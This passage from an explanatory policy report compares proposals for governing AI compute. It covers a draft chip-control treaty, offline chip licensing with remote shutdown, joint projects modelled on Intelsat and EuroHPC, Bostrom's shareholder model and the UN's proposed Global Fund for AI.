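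An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to consent to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved training methods. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the agreement and make suggestions, but the council could amend the text without their consent. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the rules adaptable.

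Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues find a precedent for including Taiwan in nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar declaration about chips and open its factories to routine and surprise inspections. This avoids the question of Taiwan's legal status but leaves its chip industry exposed, because transfers of chipmaking equipment need the council's consent even between parties. China could therefore block new lithography machines for TSMC, and Taiwan would have no seat on the council.

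A party accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the party give up chips or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that any state or company was working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits, a party could also take "protective actions" without waiting for the council. These range from cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes on a data centre, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first, a requirement North Korea did not face when it left the NPT.

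Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Because the council acts by consensus, either could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Baruch wanted to remove this kind of veto. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. They might expose a violation, but a state could then respond only by withdrawing, imposing sanctions on its own or attacking a nuclear power. The threat of military strikes is more credible against smaller states.

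The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because training methods keep getting more efficient, so a limit on compute alone would soon stop working. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people.

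### The pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to stop the largest training runs, but they would build the limit into the chips and their supply. One of their methods is offline licensing. A chip would be licensed for a set number of operations and would then stop, or slow severely, until its owner obtained a new licence from a national regulator or an international body. The owner could load the licence from a physical device, so the method would work even in a data centre with no internet connection.

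An international body modelled partly on the IAEA would register AI chips and track them from factory to data centre. Countries that make the chips would agree on production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled medicines. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as an example of a training limit but do not set one. They suggest that experts lower the limit whenever tests show that smaller training runs can match older, larger ones.

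If a government or company broke the rules, the licensing body could withhold the next licence, and some chips could disable themselves. This would be quicker than sanctions and much less dangerous than an air strike. But it would also give whoever issued the licences great power over other countries' economies, and Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch for this reason. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch, but no one has worked out the details.

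| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on sites? | Governments and companies; the joint project builds in the United States | Owners and governments, but the technical body can demand fewer sites | Governments and companies, subject to certification and audits |
| Who gets chips? | States that the agency finds compliant | Parties; a presumption of denial for everyone else | Approved buyers, within quotas |
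| What follows a breach? | Loss of new advanced chips until the state complies | Sanctions, surrender of chips and, as a last resort, force | Withheld licences, disabled chips, fines and trade sanctions |

The three proposals mostly let governments and companies choose where to build data centres, provided inspectors can get in, and none revives Baruch's idea that an international authority should own the dangerous plants. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. They also mention, but leave out of the draft, the bolder option of building important data centres in third countries, where other parties could seize them if the owner's government withdrew.

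### Where chips differ from uranium

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that training, like enriching uranium, is a physical process that outsiders can monitor before a dangerous model exists. The reply holds for training, but anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them, which nobody can do with uranium. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the draft's limit by mid-2025. Many are freely available, so the draft restricts further training of these models but does not try to stop people from using them.

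Even training limits have loopholes that uranium controls lack. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit. Another developer could split a training run among several cloud companies. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

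Factories also make millions of AI chips a year, most of them for ordinary business use. Under the NPT, by comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Belfield would control only advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Only a handful of companies can carry out the training runs that Belfield wants to regulate. This argument is much less convincing for a limit of 16 chips, which would affect many universities and small firms. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but might struggle to find those with fewer than 100. They propose moving small clusters into monitored data centres and letting the owners use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

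Another difference is the time available to react. A state that diverts reactor fuel usually needs months to turn it into a bomb. A large AI data centre could break the draft's training limit almost immediately. At half its mid-2026 peak of 2.20 × 10²¹ operations per second, Colossus 2 would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.10 × 10²¹) ≈ 900 seconds, or 15 minutes

The draft allows 24 hours' notice for a surprise inspection, which would be too late to stop a 15-minute training run, although a model trained that quickly would not be a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors or monitoring equipment at every declared site at all times. If monitoring could not rule out a violation, the operator would have to switch off the chips. That may happen often at first, because Ansari finds that the inspection tools a treaty needs most are the least developed.

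Unlike stored uranium, a stockpile of AI chips soon falls behind because new chips improve every year, so Belfield expects a refusal to sell new chips to hurt a state within a few years or even months. Better training methods, however, make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, after five years 16 H100s could do what once took almost 3,900. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but a ban on designing better chips would also keep old ones from becoming obsolete. A state with a large stockpile would then lose little when others refused to sell it more, at least until its chips wore out. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues keep force in reserve and require a departing state to give up its clusters.

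Some critics argue that the IAEA has failed and is a poor model. Belfield disagrees, citing its success in building agreement on safeguards and in detecting violations. How good that record is depends on the treaty's aim. Belfield wants to make misuse rarer, and by that standard four additional nuclear powers in more than half a century is a respectable result. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war, so a treaty that worked as well as the NPT would fail by their standard.

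Belfield also accepts that a chip treaty could seem as unfair as the NPT, which divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. In 2024, Belfield warned that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access because they lacked adequate AI regulation. Both have since obtained American chips through bilateral deals, whose known conditions do not include international inspection of their AI rules. As long as the United States offers such deals, a state that can meet its terms has little reason to admit foreign inspectors in exchange for chips.

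## Joint ownership: proposals modelled on Intelsat, CERN and Europe's shared supercomputers

Some researchers propose that states jointly own the computing power behind the most advanced AI, rather than leave data centres with their present owners and inspect them under a treaty. They hope a single shared project could slow down at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. They also want other countries to have a say over a technology the United States might otherwise control alone. The main precedent is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States founded with its partners in 1964.

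### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union led the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system that would mainly have linked rich countries. The US government wanted one that also reached developing countries, to win them over from the Soviet Union. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, finds that the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, but still needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. A system imposed by one power would also have won over fewer countries.

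Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a satellite communications network with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements founding Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Each member invested capital and paid for the service it used, and in return received a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data.

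Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members reduced every founder's share in proportion, but together they could never hold more than 17 per cent, which kept the American share above half.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes besides its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet with the votes of those three countries alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

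Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. To get favourable terms quickly, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones later, by which time all sides expected its technological lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent regardless of how much the United States used the system, ended COMSAT's management after a transition lasting until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

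Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support a network meant to win over the developing world. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, is a more familiar model for shared AI development. It does basic research, publishes its results and sells no commercial service. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. Forethought prefers Intelsat because it expects the main uses of advanced AI to be commercial. CERN's openness would also be a problem for a project that had to keep its models secret, and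 the United States, which is not a member of CERN, would be unlikely to accept a single vote among many.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill adapts the 1964 arrangement to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and presents the plan, which includes a draft treaty in plain English, as work in progress.

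The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is even more important to it, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. He assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. China and Taiwan could buy shares afterwards, as could other states and large companies.

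Members would need the project's approval to train any model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to let the project verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Colossus 2, running at half its mid-2026 peak speed, would take about ten and a half days to reach it, compared with 15 minutes for the treaty's limit.

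The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. Although the plan is meant to reduce the dangers of AGI, this would make AGI arrive sooner. MacAskill accepts that in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project stop for a few months when it needs to. As with export controls, this works only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, but under MacAskill's plan other governments would have at least some influence over that choice.

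States outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the training limit and did not attack its members. They would receive some of the project's profits, restricted access to its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

MacAskill would put half of the project's compute in the United States, where power is generally cheaper and easier to expand, and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them required at least six of the nine founders.

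One method MacAskill suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which could divide the key to the encrypted weights among the founders. The project would choose a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, whose value at zero is the key. Each founder would get a different point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, so any six founders could calculate the key, but five working together would learn nothing about it because their points would be compatible with every possible key.

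This protects weights in storage, but a running model needs its weights in a form the chips can use, and half of the chips would be on American soil. If the United States seized those sites, the partners would depend on the shutdown switches, which MacAskill concedes it might refuse to accept. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its share if others break the agreement. The partners could then shrink the project but not stop the American part of it.

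### What 52 per cent can decide

MacAskill ties votes to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. States in good standing would get 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to other states and companies, but companies would have no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model that the project has just trained. It is short by:

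66.7 − 52 = 14.7 per cent of the votes

The other eight founders together have 15 per cent, which is just enough if they all agree. The table shows the results for other combinations, assuming that those eight have equal shares and that states hold and vote all the rest.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
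| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | Passes | Passes only under the draft treaty |
| United States, five other founders and all states in good standing | 71.4% | Passes | Passes |

The fifth row has two possible outcomes because MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty does not. With this requirement, the United States needs the support of at least five other founders, and any four founders can block a major decision. Without it, the United States could ignore its closest partners if enough later buyers supported its position.

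The United States could therefore block any deployment of a model, but it could not deploy one alone. It could also veto any penalty against itself, because enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision. The size of a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could decide it alone, provided it followed a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes.

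The shares that companies buy create a further problem. If these shares simply drop out of the count, everyone else's share of the votes rises. With all 23 per cent in company hands, the American share would be:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

That is more than two-thirds. The same could happen in the project's first years, before it had sold those shares, if only issued shares counted. The draft treaty does not specify whether they would be counted this way. If they were, and the founders' consent was not required, the United States could make every decision alone.

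### EuroHPC: computing time in proportion to payment

Europe already has jointly owned supercomputers that no single country controls. The EU created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, in 2018. Its members are all the EU countries and several others, such as Norway. A 2021 EU regulation sets out who pays for each machine and who may use it.

The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful supercomputers, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. It pays up to 35 per cent for the next class down. The EU's share of computing time matches its share of the cost, and the host countries get the remainder. A country that already hosts one of these machines must normally wait five years before it can compete for the next generation, which helps spread them across Europe.

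The EU's share of the time is free for public-sector users and for some research and innovation by companies, especially small ones. Companies pay market prices for other commercial work, which can use at most 20 per cent of the EU's time. If the EU paid for half of a machine, companies could therefore buy no more than a tenth of its total time.

The European Commission casts the EU's votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and these always make up 50 per cent. The states hold the other 50 per cent, which they divide in different ways for different decisions. On general administration each state has an equal vote. Decisions about buying and running a particular supercomputer are open only to its funders, whose votes depend on what they contributed, and need 75 per cent of the total. The Commission then requires support from states with at least half of the states' votes:

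50 + 25 = 75 per cent

The states in EuroHPC cannot decide without the European Commission either. Even the largest funder needs partners to buy or run a machine. In MacAskill's project, by contrast, the United States could make ordinary decisions with its own votes. EuroHPC can work this way partly because none of its members could credibly threaten to build the world's leading AI systems alone.

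### The gigafactories

The EU now wants EuroHPC to support larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI supercomputers.

The EU will own much less of these sites. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU covers up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or buys computing time of equal value, and participating states must at least match its contribution. A consortium, usually including private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and the states match it, together they receive 34 per cent of the computing time.

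The consortium also needs approval from the Commission and the states that fund a site before it changes the site's ownership or strategic purpose, moves critical assets out of the EU, or gives access to foreign users who might threaten European interests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats EuroHPC as a pool of public computing power that belongs to neither the market nor a single state. This describes the older supercomputers better than the gigafactories, where the consortium will control most of the money and computing time.

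The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 countries are taking part and that the Commission plans up to seven sites. Four could receive up to €500 million each from the EU and three up to €1 billion each, for a total of €5 billion. National contributions would bring public funding to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. All seven sites together would cost roughly what SpaceXAI had spent on Colossus 2 by June 2026.

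No one has won a contract yet. Bids were due on 12 November, but none had arrived by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This may not mean that companies have lost interest, since bidders often wait until the last days and an earlier informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission first moved the deadline to 3 December. The deadline for the four smaller grants was then extended to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for the three larger grants are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission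 still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

Europe will still depend on American suppliers under joint ownership. In December 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, said that Europe could not yet design and make AI chips and planned to buy them abroad (Orru, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies. Excluding them would keep the management European, but the chips would still come under US export law.

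### Leaks, delay and American control

A joint project gives more governments and more staff a chance to leak its technology. MacAskill accepts that this could make security harder, and proposes a small founding group, strict security and divided model weights in response. The Five Eyes countries already share intelligence, but four of the nine proposed founders are outside that alliance. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite programmes because of American arms-export rules. The US government has also become more restrictive with AI, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. It would have to change its policy sharply to give Germany or South Korea part of the key to a more powerful system.

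Shared projects can also be slow, as the gigafactories show. The Commission announced them in February 2025, the month work began on Colossus 2, and has yet to choose its first consortium. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* quotes a manager at a prospective Czech bidder who calls the latest unexpected delay unprofessional and says Europe needs to invest, not wait for more paperwork.

Intelsat was much faster. The United States passed its satellite law in August 1962, signed the interim agreements two years later and had a satellite in orbit within another eight months. Forethought attributes this speed to the small number of negotiating parties and the decision to leave hard questions for later. But COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed, and the Europeans couldn't threaten to build a rival system because they lacked the technology. American allies now have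 more to bargain with because the Netherlands can withhold ASML's machines, and Forethought expects this could slow talks.

The objection to American control is harder to answer because the plan depends on that control. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* warns that whoever governs the first project to reach superintelligence might become powerful enough to dominate the world. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States, with 4 per cent of the world's people, would hold most of the votes in such a project. He replies that the United States would not join on worse terms, and that the likely alternative is American control with no formal role for anyone else. He suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they approach the United States, since together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project.

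MacAskill also copies Intelsat's promise of later renegotiation. New terms would be due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s, the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up future votes in exchange for early control. AGI might instead make the leader's advantage grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to accept that trade. If the other members have lost their bargaining power by the time renegotiation is due, the promise will do little to protect them.

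MacAskill has become less sure that the world needs such a project. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. Both would weaken the case for replacing competing companies with a monopoly.

### Bostrom's alternative: shares in companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model called open global investment, in which companies would develop AGI and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading developers. Each foreign country's share might be limited to 20 per cent. The host government, probably that of the United States, would still set safety rules, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose confiscatory taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Some of the data centres would be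 abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke these promises.

Bostrom's main argument is that no one would need to negotiate a new organisation, because property rights and company law have existed for centuries and AI companies already have foreign shareholders. He also argues that rich and powerful Americans who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation.

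He also argues that such a model would be less unequal than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own an asset in equal parts and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so for a project that belonged equally to all of them:

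1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the figure for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and most people in poor countries would own nothing in either case. The figure measures ownership, not votes, which could be much more concentrated. In one of Bostrom's examples, each share in the top class carries 1,000 votes, so a founder with 1,000 such shares would have as many votes as the owners of a million ordinary shares.

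Bostrom accepts that the host government could still stop a company from selling its best models abroad, and that China might build its own systems for that reason. He argues only that foreign investment would make rivals somewhat less determined to race. Shareholders would profit if the company did well but could not overrule the government that regulates it. Emirati and Qatari funds already owned part of Anthropic when Washington ordered it to cut off foreign users.

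## Access as a matter of fairness: the proposed Global Fund for AI and the claims of developing countries

Bostrom's plan would leave most people in poor countries owning no part of the leading AI companies, and all nine founders of MacAskill's project are rich countries. Many developing countries see this exclusion as the main injustice in how the world governs compute, because a few states make the decisions and the rest lack both chips and influence. They want wider access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed the most developed plan for providing it, a Global Fund for AI that would finance skills, data and computing power.

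### Three arguments against "silicon borders"

*Silicon Borders*, in The Cairo Review, makes a philosophical case for treating access as a matter of fairness. Its title refers to a dominant power's unilateral restrictions on AI chips, models and cloud services. Training a large model is very expensive, while serving one more user costs almost nothing, so the article predicts that a few providers will dominate. If one government can cut off those providers' customers, nearly every other country depends on that government's goodwill. The article draws on three philosophers to argue that this dependence is unjust.

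Aaron James holds that trade is just only if every participant gains fairly from it. His example is the World Trade Organization's strict intellectual property rules, which are fair between developed countries but deny developing countries the chance of a fair gain. Chip controls aimed at China could put countries that have no dispute with the United States at a similar disadvantage.

Defenders of the controls reply that the whole world is safer if China stays behind and the leading country has time to be careful. If they are right, Kazakhstan, which needs a licence for advanced chips, benefits from the controls, but it also faces delays and refused orders for the sake of everyone's safety. James's principle would allow the controls in that case, but it would also support compensating countries that are burdened by them without being the target.

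Laura Valentini argues that global economic systems coerce people by restricting their freedom, and that equal respect requires a justification that everyone subject to the restrictions could accept. Her argument could apply to US export controls even if a country that refuses to sell its own goods coerces nobody, because US law also stops TSMC in Taiwan from selling to a willing buyer in a third country. BIS can also penalise foreign companies that ignore its rules, as it did with Bosch in 2026.

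Whether a restriction passes Valentini's test therefore depends on the reason for it. A Brazilian university might accept a licence requirement meant to stop smugglers from sending chips through Brazil to China, but it would have little reason to accept one meant to attract investment to American data centres. US officials considered such a requirement for the largest foreign sites in their March 2026 draft.

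Charles Beitz argues that countries whose economies depend on one another owe one another justice. The Cairo Review concludes from this that they should share essential resources fairly, and it compares compute to energy and water. The comparison is imperfect because companies invented and built AI chips, which gives them a claim to the proceeds, whereas nobody has such a claim to a river. Still, a country suffers when it is shut out of an essential resource, whether nature or a company supplied it.

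The security reply to Beitz's argument is strong for the largest clusters but weak for small ones. A few hundred chips would let a health ministry adapt an existing model but would add little to anyone's military power. A government could therefore restrict the largest clusters while still allowing every country a basic amount of compute. The US government made a similar compromise in the late 1980s, when India wanted to buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered machine.

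The Cairo Review objects to weighing justice against security in this way, because some claims of justice may be strict duties that no competing interest can outweigh. Its recommendations are more moderate. It asks dominant powers to restrict only truly strategic technologies and to check whether their controls work, and it concedes that security concerns cannot be entirely dismissed. Deciding which technologies are strategic enough to restrict still involves some weighing.

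All three arguments are also about restrictions, which explain only part of the exclusion. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that most countries had no AI chips to rent from the big cloud companies. At the time, the United States required licences for only about forty destinations besides China. Many of the other countries could legally have bought chips but lacked the money, the electricity or the customers, so lifting every export control would do little for them.

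### The UN's five tiers

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". That month UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity, taking the recommendation into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which sorts countries into five tiers.

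| Tier | Typical computing power | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Very little, with unreliable electricity and internet | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own budget |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own budget |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster | Development banks, with philanthropy and private partners |
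| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Development banks, with philanthropy and private partners |
| 4, "AI developers" | Enough to train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would mainly help countries in tier 0, and some in tier 1, where private investors see too little return. Guterres wants each country to have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning some skills, compute, data and pre-trained models, as well as a national strategy. The compute would come from a small local installation supplemented by cloud services. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

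Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would run the fund, independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. Other funding may not reach every country that needs it. An African summit in 2025 announced a $60 billion AI fund, but many such announcements do not identify who will pay. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements would not necessarily cover the 48 vulnerable states that Guterres counted elsewhere.

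Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money for the Global Fund. Guterres also suggested that technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take:

$3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion in transactions

At the lower rate it would take $30 trillion. Guterres cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. Raising that much took almost two decades, and passengers had to pay the charge, while technology companies could decline to donate.

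Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns these into bonds, and Gavi gets the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Such borrowing suits training and power lines better than chips, because donors would still be paying for the chips long after better ones had replaced them. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent sum on AI, though a government in financial trouble may have more urgent uses for the money.

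### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres set the target at the top of his range in February 2026, in a speech in New Delhi. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he calls it less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 in June 2026 give a rough idea of what the money could buy:

$35.8 billion ÷ 1.112 million ≈ $32,200 per H100-equivalent

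$3 billion ÷ $32,200 ≈ 93,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 8 per cent of Colossus 2 as it stood in June, or 0.5 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's index. The real figure would be lower because small sites cost more per chip and the calculation leaves out years of spending on electricity and staff.

The fund also has to pay for skills, data and models. If a quarter of the money went on compute, it would buy about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small island states. Divided equally among them, the chips would come to about 250 each. Running at half its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 4.95 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so a country that wanted to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 would need:

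4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (250 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year

Combined in one cluster, all 23,000 chips could do the same work in about four days. A national installation would therefore be good enough for adapting and running existing models, but countries that wanted to train their own would do much better to share chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

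Other donors have promised smaller sums for purposes of their own. The UAE's $1 billion initiative for Africa finances sales by Emirati exporters, partly through loans to the governments that buy from them. An official quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) says more than a tenth of the money is being put to use. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years. According to the breakdown in 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, all of it will go to education, health, agriculture and language data, so any money for computing power would have to come out of those budgets.

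### What governments asked for in Geneva

Developing countries could make their case at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Organisations and individuals sent over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

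According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. It also stresses that developing countries should be able to develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, makes more specific requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asks governments to set up the Global Fund, make technology transfer mandatory and treat a country's training data as a sovereign resource. Mandatory transfer would require far more of rich countries than a voluntary fund, and the Dialogue has no power to impose it.

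Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. It sees more promise in coalitions of countries that pool computing resources, and cites a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint AI research projects with Latin American and African partners.

The same demand came up at the General Assembly in September, during a debate about slowing the most advanced AI. Pakistan supported a slower pace but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits.

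Guterres told the Geneva meeting that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" beside private spending on AI infrastructure. Progress on the fund has nevertheless been slow. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he promises to submit his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly "shortly". He repeated the promise eleven days later in Shanghai, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

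WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that António Guterres told the Barbados summit on 23 November that he had proposed the Global Fund for AI. The summit's closing declaration sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The General Assembly has not created the fund, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. A related UN network for sharing expertise is further along, with 27 centres in five regions.

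### The health fund and the fuel bank

Guterres's main model for distributing the money is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Since 2002 it has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries, or roughly $2.8 billion a year, so the AI fund's entire target would cover about one year of its spending. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review them, and later payments depend on results. Recipient governments and people affected by the diseases sit on the board with the donors. An AI fund could copy all of these arrangements, though it would be harder to measure whether a country can use AI well than whether patients are receiving treatment.

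The health fund can also buy from competing suppliers. Indian companies make cheap generic versions of the main HIV drugs, so a grant fairly reliably buys medicine. AI chips have no generic version, and although Huawei sells an alternative to Nvidia's chips, it does so in far smaller quantities.

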